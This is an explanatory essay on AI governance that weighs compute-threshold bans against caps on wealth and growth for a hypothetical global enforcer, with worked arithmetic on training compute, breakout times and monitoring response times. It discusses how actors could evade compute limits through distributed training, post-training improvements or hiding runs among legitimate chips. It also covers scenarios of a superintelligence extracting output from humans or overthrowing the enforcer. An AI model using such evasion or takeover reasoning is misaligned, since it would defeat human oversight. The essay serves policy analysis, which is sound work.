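# Forbidding dangerous AI capabilities without capping wealth and growth

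## The problem of rivals and two ways to limit them

Researchers, AI companies and governments have all proposed rules to control the most powerful artificial intelligence systems. The strictest proposals assume an authority that could enforce a limit everywhere, on states as well as companies. Such an authority would want to stop any rival from becoming strong enough to overthrow it, and to stop anyone from building an AI that could cause a catastrophe no matter who controlled it. It could forbid particular acts, such as training an AI model with more than a set amount of computation, and leave people free to grow as rich as they like. Or it could limit the resources behind those acts, so that nobody else became wealthy or well equipped enough to be dangerous. Forbidding acts seems to sacrifice far less wealth and growth. The difficulty is that people's resources keep growing, and so does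 their skill in using them.

### Singletons and their rivals

The usual term for an authority of this kind is "singleton", from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005). A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine and even a moral code that people everywhere enforce on one another. A treaty body would also qualify if its members gave it the means to stop any state from defying it.

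A singleton need not govern closely. Bostrom imagines a machine acting as a "subtle enforcer of certain background conditions" that its world's inhabitants would hardly notice from day to day. A global enforcer is a singleton considered only in its role of stopping others from acquiring certain capabilities. Bostrom also suggests that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could become one by using that lead to keep others from catching up, "especially in technological areas essential for its security". Here Bostrom assumes that those areas can be separated from the rest of the economy, which is the point in dispute.

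He acknowledges that a bad singleton would face none of the outside pressures that can correct a bad state, whose neighbours may overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or set a better example. This is a reason besides prosperity to keep the enforcer's remit narrow, since an enforcer with few prohibitions to administer has fewer occasions to meddle. A narrow remit offers only limited protection, however, because the power to enforce one prohibition worldwide would work just as well for enforcing others.

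The enforcer's two aims, preventing catastrophe and staying supreme, also differ in kind. Catastrophe depends on an absolute level of capability. An AI that can design a pandemic virus is dangerous whether its owner has a tenth of the world's wealth or a millionth. Supremacy is relative, so the enforcer could lose it to a larger economy even if a ban on dangerous AI succeeded completely. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, by the research group Forethought, describes one way this could happen. If an economy grows faster the larger it gets, a country that starts ahead pulls further ahead, and might in time produce the vast majority of world output. This would require very fast growth, with output doubling every couple of years, and trade between countries complicates the argument. Hoffman's *Paths to singleton* treats any established singleton as stable, because it would have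 both the motive and the ability to suppress its equals. The motive is plausible, but the ability depends on what the enforcer lets others accumulate.

### A bright line and a general cap

A port town that fears an armed coup by one of its merchants could forbid cannon on merchants' ships or limit each merchant to ten ships.

The rule about cannon is a bright line, which forbids or regulates everything past a sharp boundary that an inspector can check and leaves everything short of it free. A merchant could own a hundred unarmed ships without breaking it. The rule about ships is a general cap, which limits an actor's total wealth, growth or (in the case of AI) computing power, whatever the actor uses it for, and so stops the grain trader as well as the plotter.

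The cannon rule costs the town much less, but it has two weaknesses. First, a merchant with a hundred ships and a foundry could arm the whole fleet within a week of deciding to. Breakout time is how long an actor who now complies would need to cross the line, and wealth tends to shorten it. Second, gunsmiths may learn to make a light gun that does the work of a cannon but falls outside the rule. The town would then have to extend the rule to light guns, and later perhaps to powder and metal, and each extension would restrict more ordinary trade. After enough extensions, the rule would in effect be a general cap.

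### Compute and how to count it

Most proposed bright lines for AI limit computation. A modern AI model consists largely of numbers, called parameters, which computers adjust little by little during training until the model performs well on a large body of data. For a language model, the data is mostly text, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model.

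A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, which is easy to confuse with the total FLOP used in training. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. A slow computer can cross a training-compute threshold if it runs for long enough, just as a slow car can eventually cover a long distance.

Inference is the running of a model after it has been trained. A single request takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training, but all the requests to a popular model can together take several orders of magnitude more than training did. Developers can also get better answers from the same model by using more computation per answer. A threshold based on training compute leaves all of this out. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the existing threshold regimes and found that they all attach obligations only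 to training.

Regulators nevertheless favour training compute because developers can estimate it before they begin, outsiders can check it afterwards, and large amounts are so expensive that a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. Compute also tracks performance, since a model's average error falls fairly smoothly as training compute rises. Particular abilities arrive less predictably. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, could do almost no arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, where performance jumped. A threshold can therefore separate large training runs from small ones, but no formula gives the amount of compute at which models become dangerous.

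The capability that a given line permits also rises over time. Algorithmic efficiency, the amount of capability that a given quantity of training compute yields, increases as researchers find better methods. If it doubles, a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP produces a model that once took 10²⁵, so a line at 10²⁵ lets through a model that it would earlier have stopped. A fixed line stays at the same number despite these gains, while a falling line drops over time to offset them.

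The count itself takes one multiplication. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, explain the usual rule. For each token, the model first makes a forward pass, in which it computes a prediction, at a cost of about two operations per parameter. A backward pass then works out how to adjust the parameters, at about twice that cost. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives the reason for the doubling: each layer of the model needs two separate calculations on the way back, and each costs about as much as the forward pass. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

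training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the rule gives

6 × 10¹¹ × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

which is ten per cent short of a line at 10²⁵. With 17 trillion tokens the same model would cross it.

The rule is rough but usable. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Erben and colleagues' more detailed calculation is only about six per cent higher. A different method multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Across 23 pairs of estimates, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. In its guidelines for AI providers, the European Commission (2025) accepts an error of 30 per cent either way. For the earlier example of a model at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, that margin runs from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to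 1.17 × 10²⁵, so an honest developer could land on either side of the line. An error of this size matters little when comparing models that differ by factors of ten.

Counting by chips also shows what an inspector would look for. The Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and regulators can state any stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same performance. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 10,000 H100s would complete the example run in 26 days, while 16 would take about 45 years.

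A sharp threshold also needs a rule about which computation to count, and the choice of rule can move a model across the threshold without changing what it can do. The Commission wants providers to count the computation used to generate private synthetic training data, including samples they discard. It lets them omit failed experiments and the training of a "parent" model whose outputs they use to teach the new one (distillation). For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, Erben and colleagues count only the active parameters.

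### Lines that forbid and lines that trigger duties

*Threshold* has two meanings in this debate, and the argument for a narrow enforcer depends on the rarer one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the common meaning: a simple rule that compares a quantity with a set value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Present laws contain such thresholds. Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* date its powers to enforce these duties, including by fines, from 2 August 2026. The Commission can also demand the recall of a model. But exceeding the threshold is lawful, and developers do it routinely. By mid-2025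 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, had listed 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is among them, while its smaller Llama 3 70B, at 6.3 × 10²⁴, falls short.

So far, compute thresholds above which training is forbidden exist only in proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the most detailed. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The example model, at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is below the European threshold for stricter duties but is nine times over the limit proposed here. Several models already in use also exceed that limit, such as DeepSeek-R1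 at about 4 × 10²⁴. People could continue to run those models, but training new ones on that scale would be prohibited.

Mistakes have different consequences under the two kinds of rule. If legislators set a duty-triggering line too low, harmless developers do unnecessary paperwork, whereas if they set a prohibition too low, the world loses whatever those developers would have built. If a duty-triggering line is too high, a dangerous model escapes automatic scrutiny, but the Commission can still designate it individually. An enforcer that relies only on a prohibition has no such fallback. Experience with present laws is therefore good evidence on whether officials can define and measure training compute, but weak evidence on whether a ban would stop someone determined to break it.

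### Four positions and the facts that divide them

Supporters of a fixed line think the enforcer need only forbid crossing a fixed threshold and can leave the rest of the economy alone. Supporters of a general cap think wealth and computing power turn into dangerous capability so readily that the enforcer must limit them directly. Supporters of a falling line want a threshold that drops as algorithms improve, backed by controls on chips and research. Critics of compute as a yardstick would base the rule on something else, such as what a model can do or how much its developer spends.

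Both ends of this range have precedents in fiction or draft treaties. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises the "Gatekeeper" from Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, a superintelligent AI that interferes only as much as necessary to prevent the creation of another. It resembles the enforcer of the fixed-line view, except that in Tegmark's scenario technological progress stalls permanently. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, combine their compute limits with restrictions on research and a ban on holding more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would let an international agency lower its limit "to compensate for better algorithms".

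Much of the disagreement is factual. The first question is how quickly better algorithms make a fixed limit on computation less effective. If algorithms improved slowly, or stopped improving, the limit could last for decades, but if they improve quickly, the enforcer has to keep lowering it towards amounts of computation that ordinary businesses and universities use.

Whether small holdings can be combined matters just as much. Sixteen H100s would take 45 years to complete the example run, but a thousand such holdings would finish it in about 16 days if their owners could link them without losing speed. Real links do lose speed, but *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that recent training methods could allow runs at the scale of the leading models on scattered hardware. Economic growth increases the number of small holdings even if each one stays within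 the law.

Capability tests measure danger more directly than compute does, but nobody can test a model before it exists, and it is easier to show that a model has an ability than to prove that it lacks one. Having to wait for the model is acceptable when a law uses the test to trigger duties, but an enforcer trying to prevent the model's creation needs a warning before training ends. This is the main reason compute is still a candidate measure despite its faults.

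## The case for a fixed line and nothing more

The mildest global enforcer anyone has described is Bostrom's "subtle enforcer", a machine under which people could pursue as many conflicting aims as the citizens of a liberal democracy do now. He warned against assuming that every singleton would behave like a large human bureaucracy, which tends to micromanage and to expand its own powers. A human agency that polices AI training might well find reasons to police other things, but a machine designed only for that task need not do so. Bostrom claims only that some singletons would be like this, which leaves open how anyone could ensure that we get one.

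The gatekeeper in Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* has one task, to prevent the creation of a second superintelligence. In Conn's summary, people in its world have plenty of robot helpers slightly less intelligent than themselves, and some people have merged with machines, all of which the gatekeeper permits. Technological progress still stops permanently, presumably because the forbidden invention would have produced most of the later ones. Even a narrow prohibition can therefore deprive people of a great deal if the thing it forbids is valuable enough.

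Two other scenarios on Tegmark's list also prevent superintelligence, but their drawbacks are more obvious. In "Reversion", society gives up modern technology and lives like the Amish. In "1984", a human-led surveillance state bans certain kinds of AI research. The gatekeeper improves on "1984" only if it can detect a forbidden project without watching everyone, which depends on how conspicuous such a project is.

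Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* makes a similar case for the present day. It proposes limits on computation to prevent superintelligence, and predicts that "tool AI", which people can control, would remain an enormous industry. Smaller models would still need huge numbers of specialised chips and could help researchers speed up medicine and physics. The chapter concedes that some cures would arrive later. It argues that waiting is still the better choice, because people could build more powerful AI once they knew how to do so safely, whereas they might not survive a mistake.

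Even this proposal goes beyond a fixed line. The same chapter recommends strict limits on releasing powerful models to the public, laws against AI systems that impersonate people, and some form of basic income or assets. But none of these measures caps wealth or growth.

### Why wealth might be harmless

The argument for guarding a line and leaving wealth alone has three premises and a conclusion:

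1. Only a few capabilities would allow anyone to overthrow the enforcer or cause a catastrophe.
2. Nobody can acquire those capabilities without inputs that are rare and easy to see, such as thousands of AI chips running for weeks.
3. An actor without those capabilities cannot threaten the enforcer, however rich it is.
4. The enforcer can therefore guard the inputs and leave wealth and growth alone.

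The claim that dangerous capabilities are few can still hold if the enforcer overlooks one at first. The enforcer can draw a second line when it discovers the omission, and the list of prohibitions stays short as long as there are not many more to find.

It is harder to show that wealth alone is no threat. One reason to think so is that the enforcer could grow along with everyone else. If it taxes a fifth of all output, a tenfold increase in output makes it ten times richer too. This argument works less well against a single rival that grows much faster than average. Bostrom's definition of a singleton offers weaker support. A singleton can by definition prevent any threat to its supremacy, but this describes an authority that has already succeeded and leaves open which restrictions it needs to keep succeeding.

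The enforcer would also have a selfish reason to permit growth. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, models a superintelligence that cares nothing for human welfare and is too strong for people to punish or escape. If it is patient enough, it takes only part of what people produce, because taking more would reduce what they produce later. Suppose it could seize 100 units of output once and leave people unable to produce any more, or take 30 units every year. If it values each year's income at a fraction *d* of the previous year's, the yearly takings are worth

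30 + 30*d* + 30*d*² + … = 30 / (1 − *d*)

which exceeds 100 whenever *d* is above 0.7. A cap on growth would reduce its future income in the same way. However, the people in Thompson's model cannot threaten the superintelligence no matter how much they produce. An enforcer that feared its richest subjects would have to weigh the extra revenue against the extra danger, and the model does not include that danger.

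The argument depends most on the premise that building a dangerous AI requires rare and visible inputs. If ordinary goods were enough, every rich actor would be close to having one, because money buys such goods in almost any quantity. The enforcer would then have to restrict either those goods or wealth itself. The premise must also remain true for as long as the enforcer relies on the line, even as the inputs get cheaper and people get better at using them.

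Even rare inputs give limited warning. The 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP run in the earlier example would take 26 days on 10,000 H100s, so an owner of 100,000 could finish it in under three days. The enforcer would have to notice the run and stop it within that time.

### A rule instead of a standard

An enforcer could forbid dangerous AI directly, with a law against building any system that could overthrow the enforcer. Lawyers would call that a standard, like an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed. A speed limit is a rule, and so is a limit on training compute. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by timing, since lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, while a court settles the content of a standard afterwards.

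Rules cost more to write, because somebody has to investigate in advance which speed or which amount of computation is dangerous. Standards cost more to use. Everyone who wants to obey has to guess what the court will decide, and the court has to investigate each case. In its simplest form, the comparison favours a rule when

number of cases × saving per case > extra cost of writing the rule

Suppose the advance investigation costs $50 million, and deciding whether a project complies costs $1 million under the standard but $10,000 under the rule. The rule then costs less in total if there are at least 51 projects.

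Any university or business that trains a model can check whether it is under a compute limit with one multiplication, whereas a standard would require it to judge whether the model could help someone overthrow the enforcer. This burden on harmless developers counts against a standard, even though the small number of developers training the largest models seems to favour one. Kaplow observes that people are also more likely to act as the law intends when they can easily find out what it requires. A standard also invites developers to argue for exceptions, and they know more about their own models than any official does.

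Timing matters even more, because a court that decides afterwards is no use if the event was a catastrophe or a coup. Judging each project in advance would require the enforcer to examine its inner workings, which is far more intrusive than counting chips.

A rule catches some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones. On Kaplow's account, a law's complexity is separate from its timing, so lawmakers can reduce these errors by writing a more detailed rule. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes an American example, a 2023 executive order that President Trump later revoked. The order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for most models but only 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Each added detail or revision requires another investigation, so the savings from a rule shrink if the technology changes quickly.

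### Limits that people can recognise

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) describes an informal experiment that gives another reason to keep the rule simple. Two players were shown a map, and each had to choose a line for their army to occupy without communicating with the other. The armies would fight if the lines overlapped or left much ground between them. About two-thirds of the players chose the river on the map, and the 15 who did not drew 14 different lines.

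Players chose the river because they expected others to choose it, and Schelling thinks such expectations also help hold a limit in place. Troops who retreat to a river can make a stand there, but if they retreat a little further they have no obvious place to stop. Similarly, a negotiator who comes down from 60 per cent to 50 can hold firm, while one who goes to 49 looks ready to go lower. Anyone defending a conspicuous limit can ask those who want to move it where else they would put it.

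A conspicuous line matters even if the enforcer is strong enough to impose its will. If states create the enforcer by treaty, they first have to agree on a limit. Afterwards, people below the line need to be confident that the enforcer will leave them alone. A company will hesitate to build a data centre for medical research if the enforcer might forbid it next year. The line also restrains the enforcer, because everyone can see if the enforcer moves it.

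A compute threshold only partly fits Schelling's argument, because he concludes that tacit limits must differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree. In the Second World War, armies refrained from using poison gas altogether. A limit of "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. The distinction between atomic and other weapons worked equally well as a limit in Korea. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP differs from one of 9 × 10²⁴ only in degree. A ban on superintelligence would differ in kind from the alternatives, but an inspector cannot check in advance whether a training run will produce superintelligence.

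Round numbers are slightly easier to defend as limits. Schelling mentions a car salesman whose "rock-bottom" price of $2,507.63 gives the buyer an obvious reason to ask for $7.63 off. The number 10²⁵ is round, but so are 10²⁴ and 10²⁶, and existing laws and proposals have used all three. An enforcer who defends 10²⁵ by asking "If not here, where?" therefore faces two ready answers, each a factor of ten away. Even so, a round number that has never changed is easier to defend than one the enforcer has already lowered once, so on this point Schelling's reasoning favours a fixed line over a falling one.

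### Why training compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, explain why regulators should use training compute as their measure. (The European Commission study by Erben and colleagues has the same main title but is a separate work.) Compute remains a usable measure for years, whereas tests of ability soon go out of date. Developers can estimate it in advance because they work out how long they will need tens of thousands of chips before committing them to a project. A cloud company can check it by counting the hours its chips have run for a customer, without seeing the model's design or data.

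Compute is also hard to disguise. A developer might lower a model's score on a particular test without making the model much less capable, but cutting training compute while using the same methods produces a weaker model, which is what the enforcer wants. Heim and Koessler treat better methods as natural progress rather than evasion. That distinction may matter to a regulator deciding whom to punish, but to an enforcer worried about its survival, the resulting model is equally dangerous.

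Heim and Koessler also estimate the cost that keeps small developers below a high threshold. If an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, the chips for a training run of 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million, and for 10²⁵ about $7 million. Staff and earlier experiments cost extra. By the same arithmetic, the chips for a run of 10²⁴ operations, where Scher and colleagues would begin their prohibition, cost about $700,000, which many companies and universities could afford.

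The cost is also falling. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. If that continued for a decade, the $7 million run would cost about $260,000. More people could therefore afford to cross a fixed line even if algorithms did not improve. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, only two models had passed 10²³ FLOP in 2017, and within a decade more than 200 had.

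Heim and Koessler recommend using compute only as a first filter, to identify models that need closer scrutiny. More training compute usually lowers a model's average error, lower error usually brings more ability, and more ability usually brings more risk. Each link is imperfect, and the imperfections accumulate. For example, if each link had a correlation of 0.8 and the errors were unrelated, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.51 (0.8³). They conclude that such a crude measure should trigger inexpensive requirements, such as notification and testing, or precautions that regulators can later lift. Regulators should then use more accurate measures to decide what else developers must do.

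A prohibition does not fit this scheme because it is the most burdensome requirement possible and prevents the tests that might show it to be unnecessary. However, Heim and Koessler accept more burdensome requirements where a threshold is high enough to affect only a few wealthy organisations, and a supporter of the fixed line could set the prohibition's threshold that high.

Some proposals in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* similarly place a ban above several lower tiers of scrutiny, with exceptions for a multinational safety consortium or for runs with strong evidence of safety. But setting the ban higher lets through more dangerous models, and the exceptions bring back the case-by-case judgements that a rule was meant to avoid.

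### When the danger moves and the line does not

Someone could accept every premise today and still doubt that the line will work in ten years. A fixed compute line works only if the same amount of compute keeps producing roughly the same degree of danger. Better training methods weaken the link between compute and danger, as do improvements that developers make to a model after its main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these later improvements can match the effect of a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the upper end, the example model of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, legal under a line at 10²⁵, would perform like one trained with 1.8 × 10²⁶.

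The line itself encourages such improvements. Keep The Future Human expects companies that can no longer build bigger models to put their resources into improving smaller ones. This helps the economy below the line, but it also makes the line less effective.

An enforcer could allow for some drift in advance. Heim and Koessler suggest a margin of about a factor of ten to cover improvements after training, so an enforcer that thought danger began at 10²⁶ would draw the line at 10²⁵. That margin covers a little over three doublings of efficiency. Heim and Koessler also expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give the enforcer time to notice, but it would still have to be willing to move the line.

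Supporters of a fixed line can reply that an enforcer far ahead of everyone else need not worry about some drift. Suppose the enforcer trained its own AI with 10²⁸ FLOP and limits everyone else to 10²⁵. If a new method makes training ten times more efficient, the best legal model improves as though its developer had used 10²⁶. But the enforcer can adopt the method too, and its next model improves as though it had used 10²⁹, so it keeps its thousandfold lead. Better algorithms need not threaten the enforcer's supremacy if it learns of them soon after others discover them.

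Rivals could still cause a catastrophe, since the enforcer's lead over them doesn't stop efficiency gains from bringing a dangerous ability below the line. The lead would then protect the public only if the enforcer could use it to produce defences, such as vaccines, quickly enough. Keep The Future Human says society can probably manage tool AI, at least while the tools remain about as powerful as the best systems available when the paper was written, but a fixed line does not keep them at that level.

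The reply also requires an enforcer that already has the AI it forbids to others. The gatekeeper does, because it is itself superintelligent. The coalition that Scher and colleagues propose would ban large training runs for its own members too, so it would not have a growing stock of more powerful models in reserve. It would have to rely on the line itself, and each gain in efficiency would bring the most capable legal model closer to the danger the line was meant to prevent.

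## The case for capping wealth and growth themselves

Even if training methods never improved, a fixed limit would have another weakness, because people who obey it can still grow richer. A company that never trains a model above the limit can buy chips to serve its customers, build power plants to run them and hire engineers who know how to link them together. All of this is legal and would help the company exceed the limit quickly if it ever decided to. People who favour a general cap would limit the build-up itself, because the enforcer may have too little time to react once it is complete.

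### How growth shortens breakout time

A single division gives the breakout time:

breakout time = line in FLOP ÷ operations per day that the actor can divert

Suppose the line is at 10²⁷ FLOP and a company owns 100,000 H100s, each of which performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so together the chips perform about 3.46 × 10²⁴ operations a day:

10²⁷ ÷ (3.46 × 10²⁴) ≈ 290 days

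With a million H100s, the company would need 29 days. If it started with 100,000 and doubled its stock every year, it would cut its breakout time to nine days after five years without breaking the law.

The formula counts only the chips that the actor can divert, since most of a company's chips are busy with paying work. A company with 100,000 chips would have to stop serving its customers for most of a year, and they would notice. A company with a million could complete the same run in the same 290 days using a tenth of its chips, while the rest kept serving customers. Wealth therefore makes a violation easier to hide as well as faster.

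Money that an actor has not yet spent on chips is less of a threat. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a country outside an agreement that acquires enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and the fastest planned at gigawatt scale will take twelve. Finke therefore suggests letting members withdraw on four months' notice, so that they could stay ahead of such a country. An actor whose data centres already serve legal customers has nothing left to build, so the enforcer loses those months of warning.

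*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the effect of growth on two rival countries that agree to pause AI development. Each country's stock of computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause. The trailing country starts six months behind. It would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly resumed work on the first day, but only 5.74 months if it did so after both countries had kept the agreement for two years.

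Under the simple formula, four doublings would cut breakout time to a sixteenth. In Gan's model, they cut it only by about half, because Gan measures the time needed to reach a level of capability rather than an amount of computation. Quadrupling research computing power only doubles the pace of research. The lagging country also makes much of its early progress by learning from the leader, which extra chips do not speed up.

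As the time to respond shrinks, each country has to monitor the other more closely to deter cheating. The agreement fails when the necessary monitoring costs more than a country gains from the pause, which happens after 18.9 months in Gan's example. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a five-year pause, which is longer than the agreement lasts in Gan's example even with monitoring at half the cost.

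These numbers are illustrative rather than measured. The countries in Gan's model can also withdraw, whereas a global enforcer does not need its subjects' consent. But the enforcer would still have to pay for monitoring, and growth would make the same rule more expensive to enforce. If the countries also stopped adding computing power, the lagging one would still need 12 months to catch up however long the pause lasted. A cap would give the enforcer the same benefit.

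### Promises that a growing actor cannot make

A rich company might sincerely promise never to develop the forbidden AI capabilities, but it cannot bind the much stronger company it will be in ten years. The political scientist James Fearon calls this a commitment problem, and in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) he shows how it can lead two states to fight even when neither misunderstands the other.

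In his model, two states repeatedly divide something they both want, and one of them expects to become stronger. Once it has, it will demand a larger share, and the other will have to give way or fight a war it is by then less likely to win. Both states foresee this and would prefer a lasting compromise to a war, but no third party can make the growing state keep a promise. The declining state may then do better to attack while it is still ahead.

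Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derives a simple condition for when this happens. Let *D* be the increase in the growing side's chance of winning a war, and *d* the fraction of everything at stake that the war would destroy. If both sides care enough about the future, the declining side attacks when

*D* × (1 − *d*) > *d*

Suppose a country's chance of defeating the enforcer is about to jump from 5 to 30 per cent, so that *D* is 0.25. If a war would destroy 10 per cent of what is at stake, the left side is 0.225 and the right side is 0.1, so the enforcer attacks now. If the war would destroy 40 per cent, the left side is 0.15 and the right side is 0.4, so the enforcer holds back.

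The speed of the increase matters as much as its size. If the same increase came in five equal steps, each would contribute only 0.045 to the left side, and the two could keep adjusting their terms peacefully. Powell concludes that large, rapid shifts in power cause war. If so, an enforcer has more reason to limit how fast its subjects grow than how rich they eventually become.

Fearon adds that the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack. German leaders in 1914 worried that a stronger Russia would pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans. Fearon thinks this made them more willing to risk war, though he doubts that it caused the war by itself. Likewise, a subject that owned half the world's chips could threaten the enforcer without secretly crossing the line, by openly demanding that the enforcer raise it. The enforcer might have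 to agree.

International politics lacks a third party that can enforce bargains between states. A singleton can enforce a bargain between two of its subjects, but nobody can enforce one between the singleton and a subject who might outgrow it. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to states racing to build superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one of them succeeds. The same danger could return under a singleton whenever a subject grew fast enough to become a rival.

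A cap might then benefit even those it restricts. In Fearon's model, a growing state can gain by giving up some of its new strength, because this may prevent an attack. Similarly, a company might prefer a ceiling on its data centres to having the enforcer seize them.

Powell describes another route to war, in which deterring an enemy for ever costs more than fighting it once. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote that the cost of keeping ahead of Soviet nuclear forces indefinitely "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". An enforcer that had to watch ever larger data centres might likewise decide that destroying them would cost less, and a cap would be a milder way to reduce the expense.

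### The nearest proposals

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) comes closest to proposing a limit on wealth. Bostrom worries that competition could favour agents that work without rest, or that are not conscious, over agents who enjoy art, friendship and play. Even if the more efficient agents respected others' property, they would own a growing share of the world's wealth. A singleton could counter this by taxing these agents, restricting what they may own and forbidding anyone to create the most dangerous kinds.

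However, these limits apply to particular kinds of agent and let total wealth grow. Bostrom prefers a tax to a ban because a tax would leave the efficient agents doing the work they do most productively. His main aim is also to preserve things worth having, although he adds that a singleton must prevent internal developments from overturning its constitution. He thinks it could still permit experiments, since it could intervene later if one went wrong.

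A tax of this kind could protect the enforcer's supremacy without stopping growth. Suppose one group's wealth grows by 10 per cent a year and everyone else's, including the enforcer's, by 5. In about 50 years, the ratio of the group's wealth to everyone else's would be ten times what it is now. A tax that took half of the group's gains each year would keep the ratio constant while everyone's wealth continued to grow. The tax would do much less to prevent a catastrophe, which does not depend on anyone's relative wealth.

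In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), the computer scientist Bill Joy argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. According to an article published by IATP, an American institute for agricultural policy, he cited the US government's decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent. He also thought verification would require scientists to adopt strict codes of ethics. Relinquishment covers far more than a compute line does, since it could close whole areas of research, but it doesn't limit anyone's wealth.

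MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (2000) rejected Joy's remedy, calling it arrogant to suppose that human logic can anticipate the effects of what people do. If that is right, it also counts against banning specific capabilities, because somebody has to choose them in advance. A general cap needs less foresight because it would reduce the resources available for every dangerous project, including those nobody had thought to prohibit. This is perhaps the best reason to prefer a cap, and it is stronger when the enforcer is less sure that its list of banned capabilities is complete.

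Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes in *d/acc* that the world should be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, but only in an emergency. Makers of industrial AI hardware would fit it with a chip that lets it run only if it receives signatures from three international bodies every week. The signatures would work for all such hardware or for none, so nobody could secretly exempt an army. The control would not apply to laptops and other consumer devices.

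An even cut of 90 per cent would lengthen a breakout time of 29 days to 290, and a 99 per cent cut would lengthen it to about eight years. Until an emergency, owners could accumulate as much hardware as they liked. But Buterin calls the scheme a stopgap, because he expects that within about five years a laptop will be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do now. He would also use it only if legal liability for harm proved too weak.

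Buterin explicitly rejects economic degrowth as a general strategy. Growth has done people a lot of good, and in a world without totalitarian control, whoever cheats on a slowdown gets ahead. A global enforcer might be able to stop the cheating, but only by acquiring much of the control that he wants to avoid.

A critic of the fixed line could infer from these writers' concerns that protecting an enforcer requires a permanent cap on total wealth, though none of the writers defends a cap for that purpose. The critic would argue that if growth keeps shortening breakout times, and growing actors cannot bind themselves, the enforcer has to limit growth.

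### Whether the enforcer can respond in time

The inference fails if the enforcer is fast enough. A breakout time of 29 days is dangerous if inspectors visit every three months, but not if they notice a forbidden run within a week and can cut off its electricity the next day. The enforcer needs

breakout time > time to detect + time to stop the run

If the right-hand side is the enforcer's response time, the largest stock of chips it can safely let one actor hold is

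line ÷ (operations per chip per day × response time)

If the line is 10²⁷ FLOP and the enforcer takes ten days to respond, it can tolerate about 2.9 million H100s. If it could respond within a day, it could tolerate 29 million. Better monitoring can therefore replace a stricter cap. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, mention a similar choice. An authority could stabilise the world against a dangerous technology by centralising control of it, or by monitoring others closely enough to intercept any destructive use in time.

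Enforcers cannot keep up with growth forever by responding faster. If the largest holding of chips doubled every year, an enforcer that began with ten days to respond would have about 14 minutes after a decade. No committee could investigate and decide in that time, though an automatic shutdown might work. Even Buterin's weekly signatures would be too slow to stop an owner of ten million H100s, who could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in under three days. The case for a cap is stronger over decades than over the next few years, as long as the line stays fixed and chips keep multiplying.

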